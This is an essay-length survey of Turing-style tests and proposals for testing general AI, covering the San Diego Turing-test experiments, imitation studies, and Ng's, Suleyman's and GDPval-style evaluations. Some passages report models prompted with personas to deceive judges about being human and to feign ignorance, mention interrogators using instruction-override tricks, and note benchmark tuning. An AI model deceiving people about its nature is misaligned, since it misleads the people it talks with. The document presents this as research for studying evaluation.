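The 284 participants in the five-minute experiment were 126 undergraduates at the university and 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator typically sent each witness about four, none longer than 300 characters. The software delayed the machines' replies according to their length, so that speed would not give them away.

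Jones and Bergen gave the language models two kinds of prompt. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. This prompt also included the rules, some recent news and a few facts the human players would all know, such as what they were earning. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also entered the 1960s program ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

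| Machine witness | Prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4o's 21% is easy to misread. It played only with the basic prompt, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4.5's 36%, not its 73%.

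The ELIZA result partly answers Hayes and Ford's objection to an experiment that aims to detect nothing. If the interrogators had been guessing or not paying attention, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won fewer. This defence matters little for GPT-4.5, because interrogators chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance would predict. It matters more for Llama 3.1, which is counted as passing because its win rate was not significantly below 50%. By that standard, both models also passed with the basic prompt among the Prolific participants, though only in about 70 games each. The standard is a poor one because it gets easier to meet as the experiment gets smaller.

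A win rate of 73% is also odd in a test of whether people can tell two things apart. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen reply that two human witnesses wouldn't always split the votes evenly either, because some people come across as more human than others. Interrogators can't observe humanness directly, so they compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

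For the fifteen-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants from Prolific and did not let them stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Over 396 games, GPT-5 won 59% and Llama 3.1 won 56%, both with the persona prompt, while ELIZA won 17%. The median conversation now had 22 messages. Llama's win rate among Prolific participants was nine points lower than in the short games, but that drop could easily be chance. Tripling the time did not enable interrogators to identify the models reliably, though an hour might.

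### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games mostly chatted. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the strategies interrogators used, and a game could count under more than one. In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50% they asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

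Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions. Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish against his own Loebner-winning program. Few interrogators tried either method, though, and those who did may just have been better at the game. The popular questions were less useful, and asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, probably because the models had trained on a lot of writing about such things.

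Interrogators gave similar kinds of reasons for choosing one witness over the other. They most often cited the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many reported a gut feeling. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls Turing's game a test of the observer's gullibility, and the fact that interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time gives this some support. But many of them did so because ELIZA seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of AI. Their idea of how an AI talks didn't fit ELIZA, a program older than most of them.

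The undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific participants. They did better with almost every strategy, so the fact that they asked more logic and mathematics questions probably doesn't explain the difference. Jones and Bergen suspect that sharing a campus and its slang with the human witness helped. Nothing in the exit survey consistently predicted who would be good at the game, not even how much people knew about language models or how often they used chatbots.

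### Hiding what the machine knows

A language model can answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and medieval history within seconds. No single person can, so a model that does this in the game reveals that it is a machine. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. One explained that the witness had missed something "any AI should know". To win, a model therefore has to judge what an ordinary person would not know and convincingly feign ignorance of it. Turing expected something similar with arithmetic, where he thought a machine would make mistakes on purpose.

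More knowledge helps a machine converse up to a point, but beyond that it has to hide the extra knowledge to pass as human. The test's score therefore can't track general intelligence, because it ranks a machine that answers every question correctly below one that doesn't answer the hard ones. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that for the models the test is "a game about lying". Hayes and Ford had made a similar complaint thirty years earlier.

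The persona prompt leads to the same conclusion. It described a sort of person and a way of typing, including slang, and raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without teaching the model any mathematics, science or history. If a change of style can determine whether the same model passes, the win rate mostly isn't measuring what the model knows or how well it reasons.

Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the pass, and they are right about the pass itself. Every AI system needs some instructions. ELIZA followed rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply by admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also build the persona into a model through further training, which would remove the objection to the prompt. Jones and Bergen add that, although a machine might lose for superficial reasons, it can't win by superficial tricks alone, because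 to win a game it has to seem more human than an actual person. This argument is less convincing, because interrogators who mostly make small talk and judge by style rarely test for anything deeper.

The models' performance without the persona may be more relevant to AGI. The basic prompt gave them the goal and plenty of background, but they still didn't work out that they should sound casual and a little ignorant. Bergen distinguished the ability to appear human from the ability to figure out what appearing human would take, and thought the models were weaker at the second. Working out what an unfamiliar task requires is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and a tester who writes the winning strategy into the prompt does that part for the model.

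### Six tasks and 72,191 judgments

Machines can imitate more than conversation. For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, three in language and three in vision. They showed the answers one at a time to 1,916 human judges, who decided whether each came from a person or a machine. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026, according to the Russian news report *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026).

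The researchers also trained simple classifiers as judges. These programs learn from labelled examples which statistical features distinguish human answers from machine ones. The table shows the share of answers each kind of judge identified correctly.

| Task | People judging human answers | People judging machine answers | Classifiers judging human / machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for a photo | 67% | 46% | 72% / 83% |
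| Giving a word associated with another word | 58% | 47% | Much better than people |
| Holding a conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% / 67% |
| Naming the main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | Worse than people |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 90% / 72% |
| Moving the eyes over a picture | 63% | 50% | 79% / 80% |

In all three language tasks, people took more than half of the machine answers for human ones. They judged the human answers to be human somewhat more often, so they weren't just guessing. Averaging the two columns gives what Zhang and colleagues call imitation detectability, which runs from 0.5 if judges can't tell the difference to 1 if they always can. It was 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversation. These figures pool many models, some old and specialised. When GPT-4o did all six tasks alone, its scores were between 0.44 and 0.56.

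The result for eye movements probably reflects the judges' limits more than the machine's ability. When the researchers laid the same recorded eye movements over different pictures, where they made no sense, people's accuracy was still only 50%. People noticed something wrong only when the pattern was grossly abnormal, such as a single point repeated many times. They have no practice at judging where someone else's eyes should go, so a machine that fools them on this task has passed a very weak test.

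Whether a chatbot seems human depends heavily on the judge, as results for BlenderBot, a chatbot from before the current generation, show. Human judges rated its side of conversations with another AI as human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did for conversations between two people (64%). Yet the classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other chatbot in the study, using statistical patterns within single sentences that the human judges weren't looking for.

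Better performance also did not make a model a better imitator. Researchers usually score photo captions by how closely they match reference captions written by people. A model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP by this standard, but judges mistook BLIP for a person more often. Other pairs of models had different caption scores but were about equally hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog half hidden in a picture. If people mistake it for a wolf and a machine does too, the machine has imitated people perfectly but got the answer wrong.

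In all these tests the judges read finished answers and could not ask questions. The researchers also built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo live, much as in Turing's game, and the judges were right every time. But there were only ten such conversations, as Antipov points out, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was easy to identify because it refused some questions with stock phrases about being an AI and its replies differed from a person's in length and timing. With Llama 3 70B, whose safety training the researchers had disabled, 28 new judges made some mistakes in 188 trials, but fewer in longer conversations. Choosing the questions evidently helps judges, but Jones and Bergen's results suggest that a better model with a good persona can cancel most of that advantage.

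### Could a machine pass without being intelligent?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a Turing test of any limited length without thinking. Its builders store every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. The replies are as good as the builders could make them, so the interrogator can't fault them. But all the intelligence belongs to the builders, so Block concluded that intelligence can't consist in passing the test.

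Nobody could build this machine. Even if an interrogator had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a very conservative assumption, the table would need 10¹² entries for the four turns of a typical five-minute game and 10³³ for the eleven turns of a fifteen-minute one. By the twenty-seventh turn, it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument still holds, because it is about what is possible in principle. But it quickly becomes a weaker reason to distrust a pass in practice as conversations get longer and less predictable.

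Block's objection is strongest for short, friendly chats like those in the games. Language models aren't lookup tables, since they compose sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. But millions of people have written about their day, their job and how it feels to be in love, and a model trained on this writing can get through much of an eight-message chat without handling anything new. A more realistic version of Block's objection is that training had already prepared the machine for the questions it was asked.

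The force of Block's objection also depends on the definition of AGI. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes the problem a system solves from how it solves it, and notes that a machine may reach humanlike judgments by entirely unhuman means. That doesn't matter if AGI is defined by performance, and a table that really could respond well to every intellectual task would meet the definition. The table fails completely under a definition based on learning, because its builders had to supply each answer in advance. A test of learning has to include tasks that neither the machine nor its makers could have prepared for.

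The usual reply to Block is that the interrogation can be much harder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that Turing's game, played without restrictions by a determined interrogator, is so demanding that anything able to pass it could also do a vast number of other intelligent things. Dennett compared it with a quick test for a great city, which is whether you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch professional sport there on a randomly chosen day. A city that has all three almost certainly has much else, though these things alone don't make it great. The test would stop working if a small town heard about it, hired some musicians and athletes and rented a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett didn't think anyone would bother, but AI developers might, because they have far more to gain from passing a famous test.

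*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, which is about machine consciousness, considers a similar reason to discount good behaviour in an AI. When an animal does something clever, we can use the biology it shares with us to infer what produced the behaviour. We can't do this with an AI, which may also be especially good at producing the right outputs without the underlying ability. Behaviour is still evidence of general intelligence, which is largely a matter of what a system can do, but success on one narrow sample of behaviour supports a smaller conclusion about a machine than about a person.

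GPT-4.5 passed the game that people had debated for decades, but so far nobody has shown a language model passing the harder kind of test Dennett had in mind. The interrogators in San Diego were untrained, had no stake in their verdicts and seldom asked anything difficult. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest trying experts, longer games, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. It seems right to accept, as *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* does, that the test as first conceived can now count as passed, and to treat the result as one piece of evidence among many.

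### Could an intelligent machine fail?

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have no hope of passing the Turing test. French proposed asking "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people form unconsciously from having a human body and upbringing. For example, how good a name is "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, and how good is it as the surname of a glamorous film star? Most people prefer it for the bear, and few could explain why. An interrogator could ask a sample of people a long list of such questions beforehand, then see which witness's ratings came closer to theirs. French believed that only a machine that had lived in the world much as we do would answer as we do.

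French's prediction has not held up well. Language models have not had experiences such as owning a teddy bear, but they have learned from text by people who have, and in the word association task human judges recognised only 47% of the machines' answers. The classifiers did far better, which partly vindicates French, because his interrogator was also going to rely on statistics rather than an impression of each answer. They could still detect some difference in the pattern of associations, at least in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

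French's main point doesn't depend on the prediction. If a machine rates "Flugly" an excellent name for a film star, we can infer that it didn't grow up among English-speaking humans, but not whether it could learn a new job or prove a theorem. French compared Turing's game to a test for flight devised on an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Anything that radar could distinguish from a seagull would fail the test, including a helicopter.

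People fail the equivalent test. In one variation of the live experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the human witnesses to deceive the judge by answering like a machine, and the judges still told person from machine every time. The experiment was small, but nobody would conclude from it that the witnesses lacked general intelligence. They were bad at imitating a machine, and a machine that loses Turing's game may likewise only be bad at imitating a person.

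Using better interrogators would therefore not fix the problem. Passing against experts would be more impressive, but as long as their task is to say which witness is human, they will use any sign that identifies the machine. The methods that worked best in San Diego were talking nonsense and trying to override the machine's instructions, and both can work on an intelligent machine. Experts could keep identifying machines this way long after machines had surpassed people at every kind of intellectual work.

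### A different question for the interrogator

Interrogators in a Turing-style test for AGI therefore have to judge something other than which witness is human. They could set both witnesses problems and judge how well each one solves them. A machine would then gain nothing from making spelling mistakes, pretending not to know chemistry, or being prompted to adopt a persona. Interrogators would also have to ask for demanding work across many fields, because most people make small talk when left to themselves.

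Some researchers want to go further and stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, reports on their August 2026 article in *Science*. A test for AGI should drop imitation, but matching is harder to give up if AGI means handling the range of intellectual tasks that people can, because testers then have to find out how people do on those tasks.

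Much of Turing's design is worth keeping for this purpose. Live questioning lets an interrogator follow up a suspicious answer, and a developer can't prepare for it by obtaining the questions in advance. A human witness who faces the same questions in the same session lets the interrogator compare the machine's answers with a person's instead of guessing what people can do. The test should also include a weak system that interrogators ought to mark down, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA, because if they don't mark it down, their verdicts on the strong system mean little.

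Hiding which witness is the machine is still useful, because interrogators who know may mark it more harshly or more generously. But this will be difficult once the machine has no reason to pretend to be human. An interrogator who receives a flawless two-page answer in four seconds will know that a person didn't write it. Testers could release all the answers together, in one format and at a similar length, but some interrogators would still guess correctly. A correct guess could bias their marks, but it would no longer be enough to fail the machine.

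## Choosing what the candidate must do

The designer of a Turing-style test must decide whether the candidate should imitate a person or do what a person can do. *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which ELIZA passed as human in 27% of games and GPT-3.5 in only 14%. GPT-3.5 would have come out ahead if the test had instead asked for an essay or a short computer program, because ELIZA could write neither.

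Imitation is still worth measuring for some purposes. Jones and Bergen regard Turing's game as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine could take a person's place in a conversation without anyone noticing. This matters to people who worry about fraud or fake accounts, but much less for AGI, because someone who uses an AI for bookkeeping knows it's an AI and only wants the books to be right. In other proposals, the candidate therefore has to accomplish something. These proposals differ mainly in how much of human ability a single task is meant to represent.

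### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in January 2026. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes the candidate as either an AI system or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate to do entirely through the computer, and neither the machine nor the person knows in advance what the work will be. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

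The training period is the best feature of the design. Most benchmarks test what a system can already do, but here the candidate also has to learn an employer's procedures and respond to corrections, as a new employee would.

In his proposal, Ng doesn't specify how many judges there should be, how many days the work should last or how skilled the person has to be. He also doesn't say how the judge should decide that two performances are equally good, or whether the judge may know which candidate is the machine.

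The most serious gap is the number of tasks. Ng thinks a reasonable definition of AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, yet the pass rule covers only "the work task". A machine that passes as a call-centre operator has shown only that it can do that job. The secrecy helps, but a system that can do only half of the jobs a judge might choose will still pass half the time. If the judge chooses ten jobs independently, that system has less than one chance in a thousand of passing them all. To be reasonably sure that a system can do at least nine out of ten such jobs, a tester would want about 29 passes in a row, since a weaker system would manage that less than 5% of the time.

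A narrow system could therefore pass Ng's test if the judge happened to choose a job it was built for. Repeating the test with many jobs would fix this, but each job takes days of a professional's time, as well as the time of the judge and of anyone who plays a customer or colleague.

Ng would be happy to see every system fail. Companies that promise AGI within a few quarters usually mean something much easier to achieve, and Ng thinks this misleads students choosing a field and chief executives choosing investments. A well-publicised failure would lower expectations and make an investment bubble less likely. That motive is reasonable, but it is also a reason to set the rules before the test, so that a judge who expects failure can't keep looking for a task the system fails.

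### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI work, proposed a test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). An AI would be given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. Anyone could check the result on a bank statement. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

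The test covers planning, negotiation and persistence over a long period, but only as they apply to selling things. Suleyman meant it to detect "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the chatbots of 2023 and AGI, rather than AGI itself. He wanted it to show what a machine can do, regardless of whether it is intelligent.

The technology site Hackaday objected that most people would fail the test, and that a spreadsheet script for picking mutual funds could pass it given enough time. The second objection overlooks the deadline, since $100,000 growing at 7% a year takes about 34 years to become $1 million. But most people would fail, so a machine's failure is almost no evidence about whether it has the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

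Luck is a bigger problem than mutual funds. A fair bet has a one-in-ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and an online retailer can also get lucky, for example when a product suddenly becomes fashionable. A developer who made twenty attempts, each with a 10% chance, would have an 88% chance of at least one success to announce, so the rules would have to count every attempt. It is also unclear whether "make" in the original instruction means sales or profit. A shop that buys $100,000 of stock, sells it at cost, and does this ten times takes in $1 million but makes no profit.

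Suleyman's later, stricter wording requires the AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million legally, according to Agarwal (2026) in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. This rules out fraud, which might otherwise be the easiest way for a narrow system to pass. Each attempt still takes months and puts $100,000 at risk. It may also harm other people, and in 2023 Suleyman thought there should probably be a pause before anyone released an AI capable of this.

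### Picking the better answer

Julian Schrittwieser, who helped build the game-playing program AlphaZero, suggested a smaller change to Turing's game. In the Strong Turing Test, the judge picks the better answer instead of the more human one. The test can cover any subject the judge can evaluate, and it costs little more to run than Turing's original if the questions are short.

The judge's knowledge limits the test. A judge who can't follow two competing proofs may prefer the one with the clearer layout, so a system that writes well could beat a person who was right. Short questions also leave out a lot of what people do at work. A model might answer every question about running a shop better than a shopkeeper and still be unable to run one for a week, because that involves remembering what happened on Monday and noticing that a delivery hasn't come.

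### Coffee, school and employment

The idea of testing machines on ordinary human accomplishments is older than language models. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) collected several such tests, partly from a 2009 workshop in Tennessee.

| Test | What the candidate does | How a narrow system might pass | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
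| Coffee | Enters an unfamiliar home, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room | A robot built only for household kitchens | A capable robot and many willing households |
| School | Joins a real high-school class as an avatar on a big screen and learns along with the students | A model that already knows the textbook | Months of lessons, technical staff and a cooperative school |
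| Employment | Learns to do most of the jobs that people do for pay | A separate program for each job | Training and assessment in a huge number of jobs |

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in an interview that a robot would ever manage it. In Adams and colleagues' version, the robot has to knock, explain itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robots, and make coffee with whatever equipment is in the kitchen. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. They thought a ten-year-old could learn to do this in a week of practice in different homes. They also thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only economical way to build such a robot would be to give it a general ability to learn.

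That argument is plausible for housework but doesn't apply much beyond it. A robot that could make coffee anywhere might still be unable to read a contract, and a system that did all human intellectual work would fail the coffee test if it had no body. Since most researchers now leave physical tasks out of AGI, the test measures something related to AGI but different from it.

In the school test, staff could take over speech recognition and other perceptual work without the students' knowledge, so that researchers could study learning before machines could see and hear well. The assessment would cover how the machine approached problems, what the students thought of it and whether its presence affected their own learning. This made sense in 2012, but language models have since been trained on a great many textbooks, so a modern version would need an invented subject to distinguish learning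 from recall.

The employment test is the closest of the three to current definitions of AGI. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, argued in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. He wanted researchers to get there by building a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than many special-purpose systems.

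Adams and colleagues warned that a long list of tasks encourages developers to build what they called a "big switch statement", a program that passes each task to a matching specialist and can do nothing else. They recommended testing broad families of tasks in settings that nobody has picked in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool rather than a particular one. They also proposed testing systems on video games their developers had never seen, much as the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 later did.

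### Why the judge should invent the tasks

A fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as developers get to know it. The obvious reason is contamination, where test questions get into the training data, but tuning is harder to detect. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a model, tests them all on the same benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. Some of that version's lead will be luck, and some will come from features that help on this benchmark but nowhere else. After many rounds, the score will have risen more than the ability it is meant to measure, even if nobody on the team has looked at the questions. Ng thinks this happens with almost all current benchmarks. Developers can also spend years preparing for a public list of tasks, like the ten that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose for a bet about AI progress.

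If a judge invents a task after the developer has finished the model, the task can't have been in the training data, and the developer can't have selected a version that does well on it. Developers can still prepare for the kinds of task that judges tend to set. But if those are varied enough, preparing for them means making the system more general, which is what the test is supposed to reward.

This works only if judges use their freedom, which the interrogators in San Diego mostly didn't do. A judge might also copy a case from a textbook without realising it, or keep choosing familiar office jobs. Judges should therefore come from many backgrounds, and someone should search online for each task before the judge uses it, particularly if the candidate has internet access.

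Inventing a new task for each test means the test can't be repeated. If one system passes in March on a bookkeeping job and another fails in June on a job planning a conference, nobody can tell which system is better. A second laboratory can't check a surprising result under the original conditions, because the task is no longer new. A developer whose system fails can also complain that the task was unfair, and the judge will have no earlier results to point to in reply.

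Comparing the machine with a person solves part of this problem. If a task is unusually hard, the person will do worse too. Testers can also give each new task to several systems on the same day, keep complete records and publish everything afterwards. They could reuse a few secret tasks to see whether the difficulty changes from one round to the next. But when a model runs on its developer's computers, testers have to send the tasks there, so secret tasks may not stay secret after their first use.

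### GDPval

The closest thing to a test of this kind at scale is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI systems with professionals on real pieces of work, though the tasks were fixed. It took the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, in each, picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 occupations span fields as different as law, nursing, engineering and real estate.

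Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task is a written request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. The median task takes an expert about four hours, and the longest takes 605. Reviewers checked each task at least three times to make sure that it was realistic and that someone else in the profession could complete it.

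For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. This applies Schrittwieser's rule to finished work instead of answers. Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the first results. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave much higher figures for newer models.

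| System | Wins or ties against professionals | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | October 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

OpenAI's later launch tables don't update these figures. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a rating based on comparing models with each other, which can't show how any of them compares with a person. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leave out GDPval.

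GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% includes ties as well as wins, so it does not mean that the model does better work than a professional in 85% of cases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, notes that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. Counting ties raises the score that indicates equality above 50%. If two equally good workers tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% and so wins or ties 60%. Even so, 84.9% is well above parity unless ties are very common.

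The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the person and 0.5 for a tie, and define agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders tossed coins and never declared a tie. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, since professionals can differ about what makes a good report, but a single verdict is still weak evidence.

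The comparison was also less blind than intended because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

The other limits come from the tasks. A candidate gets one complete set of instructions, produces one piece of work and never talks to anyone, whereas real jobs often begin with finding out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. The tasks also exclude physical work, private software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. The 220 graded tasks touch on only 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks in a US government database.

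A win rate counts all losses equally, but some are much worse than others. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they usually found it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning the work would do serious harm if used, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. An employer might reasonably prefer a worker who is slightly worse overall but never makes such mistakes.

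OpenAI has also published the instructions and files for all 220 graded tasks, so outsiders can inspect them, but developers can also tune their models to them. A general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its formatting, together with some improvements to its software, raised its win rate by five percentage points even though the model itself was unchanged.

GDPval is good evidence that by April 2026 the best models matched professionals on well-specified computer work that takes people hours or days. It is much weaker evidence about jobs where the worker must discover the task, deal with people or learn from mistakes. Longer work still seems harder. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional workflows in 55 fields, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September 2026. That score measures how well the system did the work, not how often it beat a person, so it isn't directly comparable with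 the GDPval figures.

GDPval is also expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. They estimate that an expert's review costs $86 on average, so grading one model this way would cost about $170,000.

### One job turned into a test

Ng's call-centre example shows what a test of a single job might involve. The judge might invent a company that rents out water softeners, so that its manual cannot be in any model's training data. The candidates, one machine and one experienced operator, would have three days to learn the job and do it.

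Each candidate receives a 40-page manual, a price list, a database of 300 customer accounts and a program for recording what they do. They can also send questions to a supervisor, played by a member of the test staff. Actors play the customers from written outlines. They type instead of phoning, so that a synthetic voice doesn't reveal the machine, and the software delays its replies as it did in Jones and Bergen's games. Typing leaves out part of the job, since operators have to understand people who mumble or shout.

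On the first day the candidates read the manual and practise on ten customers, and a trainer corrects their mistakes. They serve twenty customers on each of the next two days. The night before the third day, the supervisor sends out a new refund rule that contradicts the manual. Several customers complain about bills that are wrong for the same reason, but nobody points out the connection. Another customer asks for the address on an account that isn't theirs. Both candidates get the same customers in the same order.

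Two experienced call-centre managers then mark the unlabelled transcripts and account records, using a sheet that the judge wrote before the test began.

| What the graders check | Points |
|---|---|
| The right action in the account record, one point for each of 40 customers | 40 |
| Getting right on later days whatever the trainer corrected on the first | 15 |
| Applying the new refund rule from the first customer it affects | 10 |
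| Noticing the shared billing fault and reporting it | 10 |
| Asking the supervisor when the manual has no answer, and only then | 10 |
| The customers' ratings of clarity and courtesy | 15 |

The graders record serious errors separately, because a good average can hide them. If the machine scores 83 and the person 78, but the machine also gives out the other customer's address, a judge who hasn't decided in advance how to treat such an error can declare either result. The point values are also debatable, as any choice of weights is.

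The first row is probably the easiest for current models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on Tau2-bench Telecom, a fixed customer-service benchmark in which another AI model played the customer. A developer could prepare a narrow system for this kind of job and earn most of those 40 points. The new rule, the unexplained billing fault and the trainer's corrections are harder to prepare for, but handling them well would still show only that the machine was a good call-centre operator.

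If each conversation takes 15 minutes and each grader spends 10 minutes on a transcript, the actors, the human candidate and the graders need about 76 hours in total. At roughly $47 an hour, the rate implied by GDPval's review costs, that comes to about $3,600. Running 29 different jobs at the same price would cost a little over $100,000, about equal to the stake in a single attempt at Suleyman's test. Inventing 29 companies, with their manuals and accounts, would cost extra, and the judge couldn't reuse any of them once the developers had seen them.

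## Choosing the people it is compared with

In the call-centre example the machine scored 83 and the human operator 78, but that lead depends on who the operator was. A trainee might have scored 50 and the best operator in the company 90, so the same machine could look far better than a human or clearly worse. "Human level" has no definite meaning unless testers specify which humans, under what conditions, and how their scores on different tasks combine.

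Two recent frameworks propose whom to compare the machine with when testing for AGI as a whole. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to test a large sample of real people and see where the machine ranks among them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a well-educated adult should be able to do, then measure how much of it the machine can do.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

The DeepMind framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues define each faculty by what a system achieves, so a machine that keeps track of facts over time has memory, however it stores them.

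Testers begin by giving the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, and they vary the format because both people and machines can do badly on a format for reasons unrelated to the faculty. The tasks should range from ones that are trivial for people, but sometimes not for machines, to ones at the limits of human ability.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how a system will handle real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire only by adulthood and through schooling.

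Finally, testers produce a profile of the system by calculating what percentage of the people it outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues would expect a system at the 95th percentile in reasoning but the 20th in social cognition to struggle in at least some real situations. They would expect a system above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

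Percentiles are easier to interpret than raw scores, since 70% correct could be excellent on one test and poor on another. But if a test of AGI required above-median scores in all ten faculties, most of the people who supplied the baseline would fail it. Half the sample falls below the median in any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. Abilities do tend to go together in people, but even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would pass.

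Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. That goes too far if "lagging" means scoring below the median. A typical person's weakest faculty would be at about the 7th percentile if the faculties were unrelated, and somewhat higher if they were correlated. It would be fairer to compare the machine's weakest faculty with people's weakest faculties. This objection doesn't apply to a machine that does worse than everybody at something, because no person in the sample has the same gap.

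### Faculties without good tests

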